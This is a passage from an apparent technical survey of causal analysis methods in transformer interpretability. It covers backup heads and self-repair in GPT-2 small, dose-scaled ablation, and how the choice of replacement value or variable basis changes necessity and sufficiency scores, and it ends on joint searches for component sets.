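A backup that is silent in normal runs looks exactly like an irrelevant component, as B did with a PN and a PS of 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that no score can tell the two apart if it uses only a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. The paper's method therefore measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads:

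score = size of effect with the primaries removed − size of effect with the primaries present

A head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large. Effect size is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's probability for each token, so the researcher does not need to specify the right answer. The researcher also does not need to test every combination of primary heads, because the change in a candidate's effect already sums all its interactions with them.

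On the indirect-object task, the primaries were the three main name movers. Earlier work had identified eight of the other 141 heads as backups. With the name movers removed, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage at similar depth, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. LayerNorm does not explain the result, since holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the figure from 94.1 to 98.3 per cent.

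Removing the three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To measure the effect of this rise, the researchers removed the name movers again and froze the backups at their clean outputs, which is the kind of contingency that Halpern's definition uses. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, the removal would therefore have lowered it by 0.85 instead of 0.28, so the response prevented about two-thirds of the loss. The backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11, nearly twice the loss they prevented, presumably because other components offset part of the increase.

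These figures support preemption, with two qualifications. The backups were already active in the intact model, where they supplied 0.57 of the logit difference. With the name movers removed and the backups frozen, the average logit difference is still about 1.72, well above zero, so on a typical prompt GPT-2 small would probably still choose "Mary" over "John". The backups preserve much of the model's preference for the right name, but the averages do not show that the name movers are an actual cause of the model preferring that name at all. Showing that would require prompts on which L falls below zero in the frozen run, or a different contingency.

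Other evidence is weaker. Across four kinds of head, the score agreed in direction with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the top-ranked induction heads completed a circuit better than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads.

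### The dose scale

Removing a component completely shows how later components respond to one size of change. It does not show whether they respond gradually or only after the loss passes some threshold. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore vary the strength of the intervention. For a component with activation a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its matched partner, let m be the midpoint between the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x). The component is then set to

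a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

A dose λ of 1 leaves the clean value in place, and a dose of −1 substitutes the partner's value, which is ordinary noising. At 0 the component no longer distinguishes the two prompts. Any replacement value v has a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. If an activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on its partner, zero ablation has a dose of −2, well beyond the partner's dose of −1. Mean ablation has a dose near 0 on average, but its dose on a given prompt pair can be far from 0. For one name mover in GPT-2 small, the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

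Ahmad and colleagues use two nested interventions to measure how a later component r responds to a change in an earlier one, called the core. They first set the core to a dose λ. Then, in the altered network, they replace r's activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt, where the core has the mirror-image value on the other side of m. The resulting fall in the model's preference for the right answer is r's contribution, E(λ). A positive E(λ) means that r raises this preference at that dose, and a negative E(λ) means that r lowers it. The core has the same dose before and after the replacement, so the damage from changing the core cancels out.

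Between doses of −1 and 1, they find that the contribution is close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is r's contribution at dose 0, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, r is called a counterweight, and if γ is positive, it is called a relay.

In the main experiments, four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model formed the core and accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect. The later components were neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 directions the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model.

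For one neuron in Gemma, the line on true statements is E(λ) = −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose. The neuron lowers the preference for the right answer by 1.06 in the clean run (λ = 1) and by 0.33 at dose 0, but raises it by 0.40 at dose −1. Someone who looked only at dose −1 might mistake this increase for a backup switching on.

In GPT-2 small, the core was a pair of name movers. Of the ten heads of the published circuit in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, was for a negative name mover that earlier research found suppresses whichever token the model is about to predict. The five backup name movers that followed the law had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

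Two of the other three heads barely responded, and the third head's response followed a curve. When the researchers included the steepest head in the core, the third head's response became a straight line and its slope nearly quadrupled. A plausible explanation is that the steepest head had been absorbing much of the response while it was free to change, although the researchers chose the extra intervention after seeing the curve.

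Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the capacity to compensate is already active in the intact model. In their account, later components exert a fixed opposing influence that ablation releases, so no backup needs to switch on.

### What a straight line can establish

A network's weights don't change during these experiments, so a backup with a threshold is as fixed a part of the model as a counterweight. The two accounts differ in how the response changes with the dose and in what the component contributes in the clean run. The table shows E(λ) for three invented components.

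| Dose λ | Backup with a threshold | Gradual backup | Opposing component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −½ | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

An ablation at dose 0 would raise the contribution of each of the three components by 1. Intermediate doses distinguish the backup with a threshold from the other two, which both have a slope of −1. Those two differ in the clean run, where the gradual backup contributes nothing and the opposing component lowers the score. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so a gradual backup would also count as one.

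In each of the four larger models, the featured counterweight opposes the right answer in the clean run, so "release" is a fair description. The term fits the backup name movers less well, because the eight documented backups together favoured the right name in the intact model. The seven counterweights listed for GPT-2 small include one of the three main name movers. Its negative slope means that it contributes more as the other two contribute less, as a gradual backup would.

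The lines also describe averages over hundreds of prompt pairs. If a component had a sharp threshold on every prompt but at a different dose each time, its average response could still look gradual. PN depends on the component's effect on individual prompts, which the average may not show.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line is an approximation. At the half doses, a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error, after allowing for measurement noise. Those doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is linear. Past dose −1 the response levels off and the law no longer holds. Apart from the test on GPT-2 small, the evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and from directions chosen because their vocabulary was easy to recognise. The count of seven heads also depends on the analysis.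 All ten qualify with a different reference run, and two of the seven no longer qualify without the clean measurement.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, estimate how much each kind of response contributes to self-repair. They removed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and found 0.97 logits of repair on the indirect-object task. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for only about a third of this (0.32), by suppressing it less. All the other heads and MLP layers added 0.51, and normalisation accounted for the rest. The 0.51 is a net figure, so it is an upper estimate for backups only if nothing in that group worked against the repair. It may also include the effect of neurons that erase less than before.

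### Reading a low PN

A low PN means something different under each of the two accounts. Suppose that head P adds 3 to L on a clean prompt, and that removing P raises a later head's contribution by 2. In one network, the later head is a backup, B, whose contribution rises from 0 to 2, and the rest of the network adds −0.5. In the other, it is a counterweight, N, whose contribution rises from −2 to 0, and the rest adds 1.5. Removing a head means setting it to its corrupted value, which is 0 for P, B and N.

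| Intervention on the clean prompt | L with backup B | L with counterweight N |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Remove P | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove P, hold the later head at its clean value | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove the later head only | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Remove both | −0.5 | 1.5 |

P has a PN of 0 in both networks, but it is an actual cause of success in both, because L falls below zero when the later head is held fixed. The first three rows are identical, so we cannot distinguish the networks by a total effect or a direct effect.

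The last two rows differ in what happens when both heads are removed. With a backup, the model needs either P or B, so disabling the behaviour requires removing both. The PN of 0 does not show this. With a counterweight, the model succeeds without either head, and removing N alone strengthens the behaviour. P's direct effect of 3 overstates its importance in this case, because N cancels 2 of it in every normal run.

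The results for GPT-2 small resemble the first column. Removing the three name movers caused a drop of 0.28, and removing them together with the eight backups caused a drop of 1.30, so the backups accounted for another 1.02 once the name movers were gone. The head with the steepest slope, which suppresses the predicted token, resembles the second column. A circuit can contain both kinds of response, and a single PN for the name movers combines them.

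### Where repair is weak or absent

Self-repair may also depend on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models on the indirect-object task, removing enough retrieval heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model recovered all of it and ended slightly above its original score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. The smaller model had more suppression to release, at 1.1 logits against 0.2 in the larger one. Responses from other heads also offset much less of the remaining loss in the larger model. A second family of models showed a similar trend. Ablation may therefore underestimate the direct contributions of retrieval heads less in larger models, although 12 billion parameters is still small by current standards.

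*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* found no second circuit in any of its four models, and little sign of repair even when the researchers removed only part of the first. They used pairs of prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. For each prompt, they measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. Noising only the 20 highest-ranked connections left between 1 and 6 per cent of the difference in this measure between the two prompts. Every other set of 20 they tried left at least 58 per cent.

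The search for a backup then adds little. With those 20 connections removed, the best circuit in the rest of the network recovered between 2 and 6 per cent, about as much as the whole remaining network had. The damage from noising the 20 connections is more informative, because an automatic backup would have preserved the behaviour. GPT-2 small, one of the four models, has backups for copying names but apparently none for this task.

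However, one of the most important connections carries the input tokens into the first MLP layer. Noising it could keep information about the verb from reaching later components, including any backup that needs it. In the circuit with P and B, this would be like hiding the subject from both heads. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a backup that bypasses these connections, but weaker evidence against one that depends on them.

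As well as possibly missing a backup spread over many connections, the search used only one measure of success and one set of prompts.

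## How the answer depends on the replacement value and the choice of variables

Whether a backup takes over can depend on the value that replaces a component's output. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method for testing claims about circuits, gives an invented example with three modules. The model normally relies on M1 and M2. Because it was trained with dropout, it has also learned to use M3 when M2's output is zero, so zero-ablating M2 barely reduces performance. But if M2's output is replaced with its output on another input, the model does not switch to M3. It uses the wrong value, and its performance falls. M2 could therefore have a PN near 0 with the first replacement and a high PN with the second.

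### A cause with no natural absence

For a drug, the alternative x′ in the definition of PN is not taking it. But an attention head writes some vector on every prompt, and no vector is equivalent to the head being absent.

An example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, shows how PN depends on the replacement value. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. If the replacement for crimson is scarlet, the bird would still have pecked, so the PN of the colour is 0. If the replacement is green, the bird would not have pecked, so the PN is 1.

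The same thing happens with activations. Suppose one head writes 4 into L when the subject is singular and 1 when it is plural. On 100 clean prompts, all with singular subjects, the rest of the network adds −0.5 on 40, −1.5 on another 40, and −3 on the last 20, so L is positive on all 100. The researcher uses equal numbers of singular and plural prompts to compute the mean and to draw the random replacements.

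| Replacement | Value written | Successes lost | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 1 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Random other prompt | 4 or 1, equally often | 30 on average | 0.3 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 20 | 0.2 |

The head writes at least 1 whether the subject is singular or plural. Only zero ablation removes this constant part, and the removal accounts for 40 of the method's 100 failures. On the dose scale, zero is at about −1.7, well past the corrupted value at −1. Swapping in the value from a random prompt changes nothing half the time, because half of those prompts have a singular subject. Because success depends on a threshold, running the model on the average of 4 and 1 is different from running it on each value and averaging the outcomes. The mean value, 2.5, therefore gives 0.2 and not 0.3.

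A researcher who uses zero ablation could call this head necessary, while one who uses mean ablation could call it mostly unnecessary, even though they would agree about everything the network does.

Such differences also occur in practice. In an informal test posted as *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, setting one head's output to zero lowered a feature's activity by 57 per cent, while replacing the output with its mean raised the activity by 7 per cent. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a large number of features, most of them zero on any given input. The two methods agreed about a different head, whose removal lowered a second feature's activity by about 30 per cent with either replacement. Mueller considers zero ablation reasonable for sparse autoencoder features, since zero is their default value.

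### Averages that the network never reaches

The mean is not always a normal value for the model, though the post prefers it to zero on the grounds that it is. For example, two neurons might encode the day of the week as one of seven equally spaced points on a circle, with values (cos θ, sin θ). The mean over the seven days is the centre of the circle, (0, 0), which the network never produces.

Now suppose that a later component adds 2(x² + y²) to L, where x and y are the two neurons' values, and that the rest of the network adds −1. Every point on the circle has x² + y² = 1, so L is 1 on every day. Replacing Monday's values with Thursday's leaves L at 1, so the PN is 0. Replacing them with the mean lowers L to −1, so the PN is 1. Mean ablation breaks the behaviour on every day, even though the behaviour doesn't depend on the day, because it moves the two neurons' values off the circle and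 so lowers the later component's output.

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates this point with a two-dimensional picture of activations, and adds that mean ablation can raise or lower measured performance. For example, a model that predicts a number may predict higher when an unimportant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation then worsens predictions that were already too high, which makes the module look useful, and improves predictions that were too low. *Causal scrubbing* therefore recommends replacing activations with their values on other, randomly chosen inputs.

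Resampled values keep each component within its normal range, but the network may never produce that combination of values on its own. If two pairs of neurons both encode the day of the week, resampling only one pair can leave Thursday encoded in one and Monday in the other.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the component supplied. Spoofing adds false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that never arose in training. They want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

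a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(output with the component set to a, original output)

The average is over prompts for the task. The loss measures how far the altered output is from the model's original output, whether or not the original was correct. No formula gives a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the prompt. Li and Janson prove that no such method can do less damage than a*. This is because the damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from the constants it could take, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. They attribute any additional damage from another such method to spoofing, because a* carries no more information about the prompt than that method's replacement does.

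The comparison covered the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The corrupted prompts replaced the original names with random ones.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with corrupted-prompt scores |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
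| Corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, a better choice of constant removes about two-thirds of the importance measured by mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of that measured by zero ablation. It also changes how the components rank. Li and Janson consider using a corrupted prompt the best of the earlier methods, because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the original and so conflicts with it less. But every prompt needs a suitable corrupted version, which may not exist for some tasks.

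The choice of replacement value also affects circuit searches. Li and Janson searched for circuits with each method, replacing every connection outside the circuit. At 1,000 connections, the indirect-object circuits found with optimal ablation had a loss 32 per cent lower than those found with corrupted prompts, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. This is partly because optimal ablation's constants are fitted to reduce the loss, while the other methods' replacement values are not. The fitted constants might also compensate for something the circuit leaves out.

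Other researchers had worked out circuits by hand for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 per cent lower than the handmade one on the indirect-object task and 42 per cent lower on the greater-than task. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the handmade ones had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower on the first task and 70 to 84 per cent lower on the second. If the handmade circuits do contain the important parts, these larger gaps suggest that spoofing inflated their loss under the other methods.

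Li and Janson also looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The standard procedure adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, then restores the clean activations of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. They replaced the noise with a constant, fitted to minimise the shortfall left after the restoration. Restoring five attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6 per cent, compared with at most 20.2 per cent under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent. Fitting the constant this way favours high recoveries, so it can't explain the lower figures in the middle layers. Restoring clean activations is a form of denoising, so PS depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, just as PN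 depends on the replacement.

These scores are average losses, not PNs. One could define an analogous PN using the constant that breaks the fewest successes, but the result would depend heavily on the prompts used to fit the constant. In the example with 100 singular prompts, the head writes 4 every time. If the constant is fitted on those prompts alone, its optimal value is also 4, so the replacement changes nothing and the PN is 0. The constant has no information about which prompt the model is reading, but it still supplies the answer that all the prompts share. In the indirect-object task, the names vary, so no single constant could supply the right name for every prompt. For subject-verb agreement, the fitting set would need similar numbers of singular and plural subjects.

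### What a faithfulness score asks of a circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model. They count six choices:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or an entire path
- what value to use
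- which token positions to replace
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Some alternatives that look interchangeable test different things. The published indirect-object circuit is a set of connections, but the original test replaced the whole outputs of heads outside it. This left every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including connections that the circuit excludes. Replacing individual connections is a stricter test. Similarly, running a corrupted prompt with the circuit restored lets clean information flow through connections outside the circuit, while running a clean prompt with everything outside the circuit corrupted does not. The indirect-object circuit also scores lower when the replacement values are resampled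 than when they are means. Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuits.

The scores can still be meaningful. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. Means and resampled values preserve what all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and remove what varies between them. Zero ablation removes both, so the circuit also has to supply the general grammar.

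The four PNs of the agreement head can be read in the same way. The PN of 1.0 measures whether the model needs the head to write anything at all. The PN of 0.6 measures whether it needs the singular value rather than the plural one, and the PN of 0.3 measures whether it needs the value from this prompt rather than from another prompt picked at random. The PN of 0.2 is harder to interpret because the head never writes the replacement value, 2.5.

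This reply seems right, as long as the researcher chooses the question before the method. It removes the contradiction between two scores, but not every score is useful. In the days-of-the-week example, mean ablation correctly shows what would happen at the centre of the circle, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model uses the day.

### Rotating the axes

Even when the replacement values are fixed to those from the corrupted prompt, the results can still change with the choice of variables. Suppose two neurons have the values (n₁, n₂) = (2, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 0) on the corrupted one, and L = b + n₁, so the second neuron has no effect on L.

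Now describe the same two numbers along axes turned by 45 degrees:

u = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and w = (n₁ − n₂)/√2

On the clean prompt, u and w are both √2, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Since n₁ = (u + w)/√2, the logit difference is L = b + (u + w)/√2. The network computes exactly what it did before, but the new variables u and w each contribute 1 to L on the clean prompt.

| Variable | PN and PS if b = −0.5 | PN and PS if b = −1.5 |
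|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| n₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| u | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| w | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

There is one cause along the original axes, and it is both necessary and sufficient. Rotating the axes gives two causes, which form an OR or an AND depending on b. Some apparent redundancy in a network could therefore come from the researcher's choice of axes.

One reason to prefer the neurons' own axes in an MLP layer is that the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such step, and its axes are largely arbitrary. Even in MLP layers, one neuron often helps represent several concepts, which is why Geiger and colleagues consider single neurons insufficient as units of analysis. *Causal scrubbing* discusses the same problem with resampling every unimportant part of a model independently, since the results would change if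 the model were rewritten as an equivalent one with different parts.

### A redundant variable in a fault tree

Adding a variable can also change the causes, even if it only names something the model already computes. Caltais and colleagues show this with the fish lock, which stays shut if the electricity fails or if the public and the operator both fail to respond. Suppose the electricity fails and the public fails to respond, but the operator is at work.

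The first model has variables only for the three failures and the lock. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, the public's failure is a cause of the lock staying shut, because the definition allows a contingency where the electricity worked and the operator failed, and where the outcome depends on whether the public failed.

Suppose we next add a variable for "the alert fails", which is true when the public and the operator both fail. The lock behaves as before for every combination of failures, but the public's failure is no longer a cause under the original definition. That definition requires the effect to still occur when variables outside the contingency return to their actual values. The alert did not actually fail, because the operator was there. With the electricity working and the alert variable back at its actual value, the lock opens. Holding the alert variable fixed as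 part of the contingency does not make the public's failure a cause either, because the public then has no influence on the lock.

The updated definition excludes the public's failure in both models, because it also tests the contingency with only the electricity restored. However, Caltais and colleagues give another pair of equivalent trees where, under both the original and the updated definition, an event that can never affect the outcome is a cause in one tree but not in the other. Only the modified definition gives the same basic failures as causes in all equivalent trees. Caltais and colleagues prove that the causes it gives in a fault tree depend only on which combinations of basic failures make the system fail. For the lock, the only cause it gives is the electricity failure.

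They see the sensitivity of the other two definitions as an advantage. An intermediate event in a fault tree stands for something real that could go wrong for reasons the engineers left out, so including it changes the model's meaning.

The proof for the modified definition relies on the absence of negation in fault trees, and so it does not carry over to networks where one component suppresses another. In the circuit with primary head P and backup B, a researcher could leave B out as a variable and write its behaviour into the equation for the output:

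L = −2 + P + (3 if the subject is singular and P = 0)

Geiger and colleagues call this step marginalisation. It leaves L unchanged for every prompt and every value of P. But B can no longer be held at 0, so if P may take only its clean and corrupted values, the outcome never depends on P, and P is no longer an actual cause of the success. For the same reason, a study that treats each layer as one variable could miss that one neuron backs up another in the same layer.

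### Erasing a fitted subspace

Concept erasure involves choosing both a replacement value and a variable. It sets the activation's coordinate along a direction v to zero, and researchers usually fit v by training a classifier or comparing averages. Whether the resulting PN is informative about the concept depends on how well v captures it.

In the two-neuron example with b = −0.5, the subject's number lies entirely along the first axis, and erasing that axis lowers L from 1.5 to −0.5. Suppose that the fitted direction is slightly off, at v = (0.8, 0.6). The clean activation (2, 0) has a coordinate of 1.6 along v, so erasure leaves

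(2, 0) − 1.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.72, −0.96)

Removing the fitted direction leaves the first neuron with 36 per cent of its value. L is then 0.22 and the model still succeeds, so the fitted direction has a PN of 0, although the correct direction has a PN of 1. In general, removing a direction that is off by an angle φ leaves a fraction sin²φ of the signal.

Erasing even a perfectly fitted direction could have the same result if the network also stores the subject's number elsewhere. The other copy could be in a different layer or token position, or in a form that no single direction captures. Geiger and colleagues mention "onion" representations, found in simple recurrent networks, as a case that may need nonlinear methods. Behaviour that survives erasure therefore shows only that the model can do without the erased subspace, which may not be its only source of the concept.

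A researcher can check whether erasure left information behind by training a new classifier on the erased activations. In the example, the classifier would easily distinguish (0.72, −0.96) from the corrupted prompt's (0, 0). The researcher can then noise what remains by replacing (0.72, −0.96) with (0, 0). This changes L to −0.5, which confirms that the success after erasure depended on information outside the fitted direction.

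A high PN can also mislead if the erased direction carries other information. Geiger and colleagues count an erasure as successful only if it produces the expected loss of ability and leaves other behaviour unchanged. Erasure also has the problem of absence, because zero may lie well past the coordinate's plural value.

### Choosing the high-level variables first

Causal abstraction offers a way to address both difficulties. A researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement, with variables that people can understand. The researcher then matches each variable with a part of the network and tests the match with interchange interventions.

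Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. If the variable for the second pair instead takes its value from an input whose second pair matches, the algorithm's answer becomes "true". If four particular neurons in the network hold that variable, replacing their values with the ones they have on the other input should change the network's answer to "true" as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

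This gives "absence" a definite meaning. If the high-level variable is the subject's grammatical number, the alternative to singular is plural, and the replacement is an activation that the network produces on a plural prompt. The theory excludes zero, the mean and the centre of the circle as replacements, because it assigns a high-level value only to activations that some input produces. The method also includes merging values, and would merge crimson and scarlet into "red" in Yablo's example. A merger is legitimate only if the results don't depend on which of the merged values the researcher uses.

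The relevant PN for the head in the first table is therefore 0.6, but accuracy also counts interventions that should leave the answer unchanged. When the replacement comes from a plural prompt, the algorithm predicts "are", and the network outputs "are" on 60 of the 100 prompts. When it comes from another singular prompt, the algorithm predicts no change, and the network's answer stays the same on all 100. With equal numbers of both kinds of intervention, the accuracy is 80 per cent. A head with no effect would have an accuracy of 50 per cent. Reporting accuracy separately for interventions that should change the answer would recover the PN.

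The test also helps researchers choose axes. When b is −0.5, replacing n₁ with its plural value changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, but replacing u or w alone does not. Researchers needn't know the right axes beforehand. Geiger and colleagues report that, for a network trained on the shapes task, one can learn a rotation after which the algorithm describes the network's behaviour under interventions. They treat any proposed division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute, and they allow nonlinear changes of variables where rotations fail.

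The tests don't determine which algorithm to use. A model with only an input and an output, joined by a single arrow, matches any network perfectly but describes nothing inside it. Passing the test also doesn't identify a unique part of the network. In the two-neuron example, both n₁ and the plane containing both neurons pass, so the analyst has to add a preference for smaller parts, much as the third Halpern–Pearl condition does for causes. The analyst also decides how high the accuracy must be, and on which inputs. An algorithm that matches the network on 95 per cent of interventions may be wrong on the prompts for which someone wants to know whether a head was necessary.

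## Many small contributions and long causal chains

Suppose nine heads each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference L is their sum minus 4.5, so the model answers correctly when the sum is at least 5. Noising one head on the clean prompt leaves a sum of 8, and the model still succeeds. Denoising one head on the corrupted prompt raises the sum from 0 to 1, and the model still fails. Each head therefore has a PN and a PS of 0, although the nine heads together determine the outcome.

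Testing in both directions identified the inputs to an OR or an AND. It doesn't identify any heads here, even when the researcher swaps up to four at a time, because the outcome changes only when at least five are swapped.

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, any five of the heads form a minimal cause of the success. There are 126 ways to choose five heads from nine, so one correct answer has 126 causes, and each head belongs to 70 of them. Four other heads have to change before any one head becomes decisive, so each head's degree of responsibility is 1/5. A continuous measure gives the much simpler result that each head supplies one ninth of the sum.

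### Do graded effects dissolve the problem?

Mueller considers the objection that puzzles about redundant causes depend on treating causation as all-or-nothing, whereas neural networks are continuous. The philosopher David Lewis's later theory of causation had moved in this direction by allowing a cause to influence how an event occurs, as well as whether it occurs. The objection works well for the nine heads. Each head shifts L by 1 whatever the others do, the shifts add up to the whole gap between the prompts, and measuring them takes nine runs.

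However, the shares alone do not determine what would change the answer. The table keeps the nine heads the same and varies only the sum the model needs.

| Sum needed | PN of one head | PS of one head | Minimal causes of success | Responsibility of each head | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (all nine heads) | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 126 (any five) | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 36 (any two) | 1/2 | 1/9 |
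| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 (any one) | 1 | 1/9 |

The top row is an OR of nine heads and the bottom row is an AND. The shares and the threshold together determine every other column, so for a plain sum the graded description loses no information if it includes the threshold.

The probabilities that Li and Pearl define for causes with more than two values can also describe the threshold. The number of active heads can serve as a single cause with ten values, from 0 to 9. The relevant probability is then the share of prompts on which the model would succeed with five heads active and fail with four, which is 1 in the example.

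In reply to the objection, Mueller argues that saturation can still hide contributors. This happens with the nine heads if the researcher measures the probability of "is" instead of L. With only two possible tokens, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−L)), or 0.989 on the clean prompt and 0.011 on the corrupted one. Noising one head lowers it by 0.018. The nine separate effects add up to 0.16, but noising all nine heads together lowers the probability by 0.98. Once four heads have been noised, noising a fifth lowers it by 0.24, about 13 times the effect of noising that head alone. Denoising heads on the corrupted prompt raises the probability by the same amounts.

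In this case the researcher can go back to measuring L. But suppose a neuron inside the network applies the same curve to the sum of the nine heads and passes the result to the output. L then saturates too, and each head looks unimportant in both directions of patching.

Mueller also points out that published circuits reintroduce a threshold. Researchers measure continuous effects, then keep only the components whose effects exceed some cut-off. The circuit contains all nine heads if the cut-off is 10 per cent of the gap in L, but none if it is 12 per cent. Reporting the effects themselves would avoid this dependence on the cut-off, and would also suit the connections that Chen and colleagues call ADDER gates.

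Graded effects therefore solve the nine-head case as long as the researcher reports them on a scale where the contributions add up. If the contributions don't add up, the researcher has to change several components at once.

### The cost of testing sets

The nine heads are interchangeable, so testing one set of each size is enough. Real heads differ, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 481 million sets of five and more than 10²⁹ sets of 28. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* that the number of ways to choose at most S components out of N grows in proportion to N to the power S if S is fixed, and exponentially if S is a fixed fraction of N.

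They look for the set of at most S components that produces the highest average score when replaced together. In most of their tests, the replacement values come from a slightly different prompt, so each test noises a set of components. For example, one prompt is "The technician told the customer that she", and its counterpart ends in "he". The score is the proportional change in the ratio of the probabilities of two continuations, here "had completed the repair" and "could pay with cash". A score of 0.2 means that replacing the components made the first continuation 20 per cent more probable relative to the second. For attention heads, they replace the attention weights, which determine how much a head reads from each position, rather than the head's output.

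To avoid testing every set, Yan and colleagues give each component a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves the component alone, a weight of 1 substitutes the value from the other prompt, and anything in between mixes the two. All the weights start at 0.5, and gradient descent then adjusts them to minimise

1/(1 + score) + λ₁ × (sum of all w) + λ₂ × (sum of all w(1 − w))

The λ₁ term favours small sets. The λ₂ term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, so that rounding the weights at the end has little effect. Both penalties grow during the search, so the method can try different sets before the weights settle. After each pass through the data, the method keeps the components whose weights exceed 0.5, and stops when no more than S remain.

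The main comparisons use five models from the GPT-2 family, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, all small by current standards. The usual shortcut is to score each component alone and take the S components with the highest scores. A greedy search is slower because it retests all the remaining components at each step. The table gives each method's score and running time in minutes for choosing 20 per cent of the heads on WinoGender, a set of 44 sentences about occupations and gender.

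| Model | Ranking single heads | Greedy search | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.041 (0.5) | 0.045 (23) | 0.044 (0.8) |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.201 (2.8) | 0.224 (357) | 0.218 (1.6) |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.175 (29) | not reported | 0.190 (3.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.042 (13) | not reported | 0.046 (3.2) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.416 (10) | not reported | 0.444 (1.9) |

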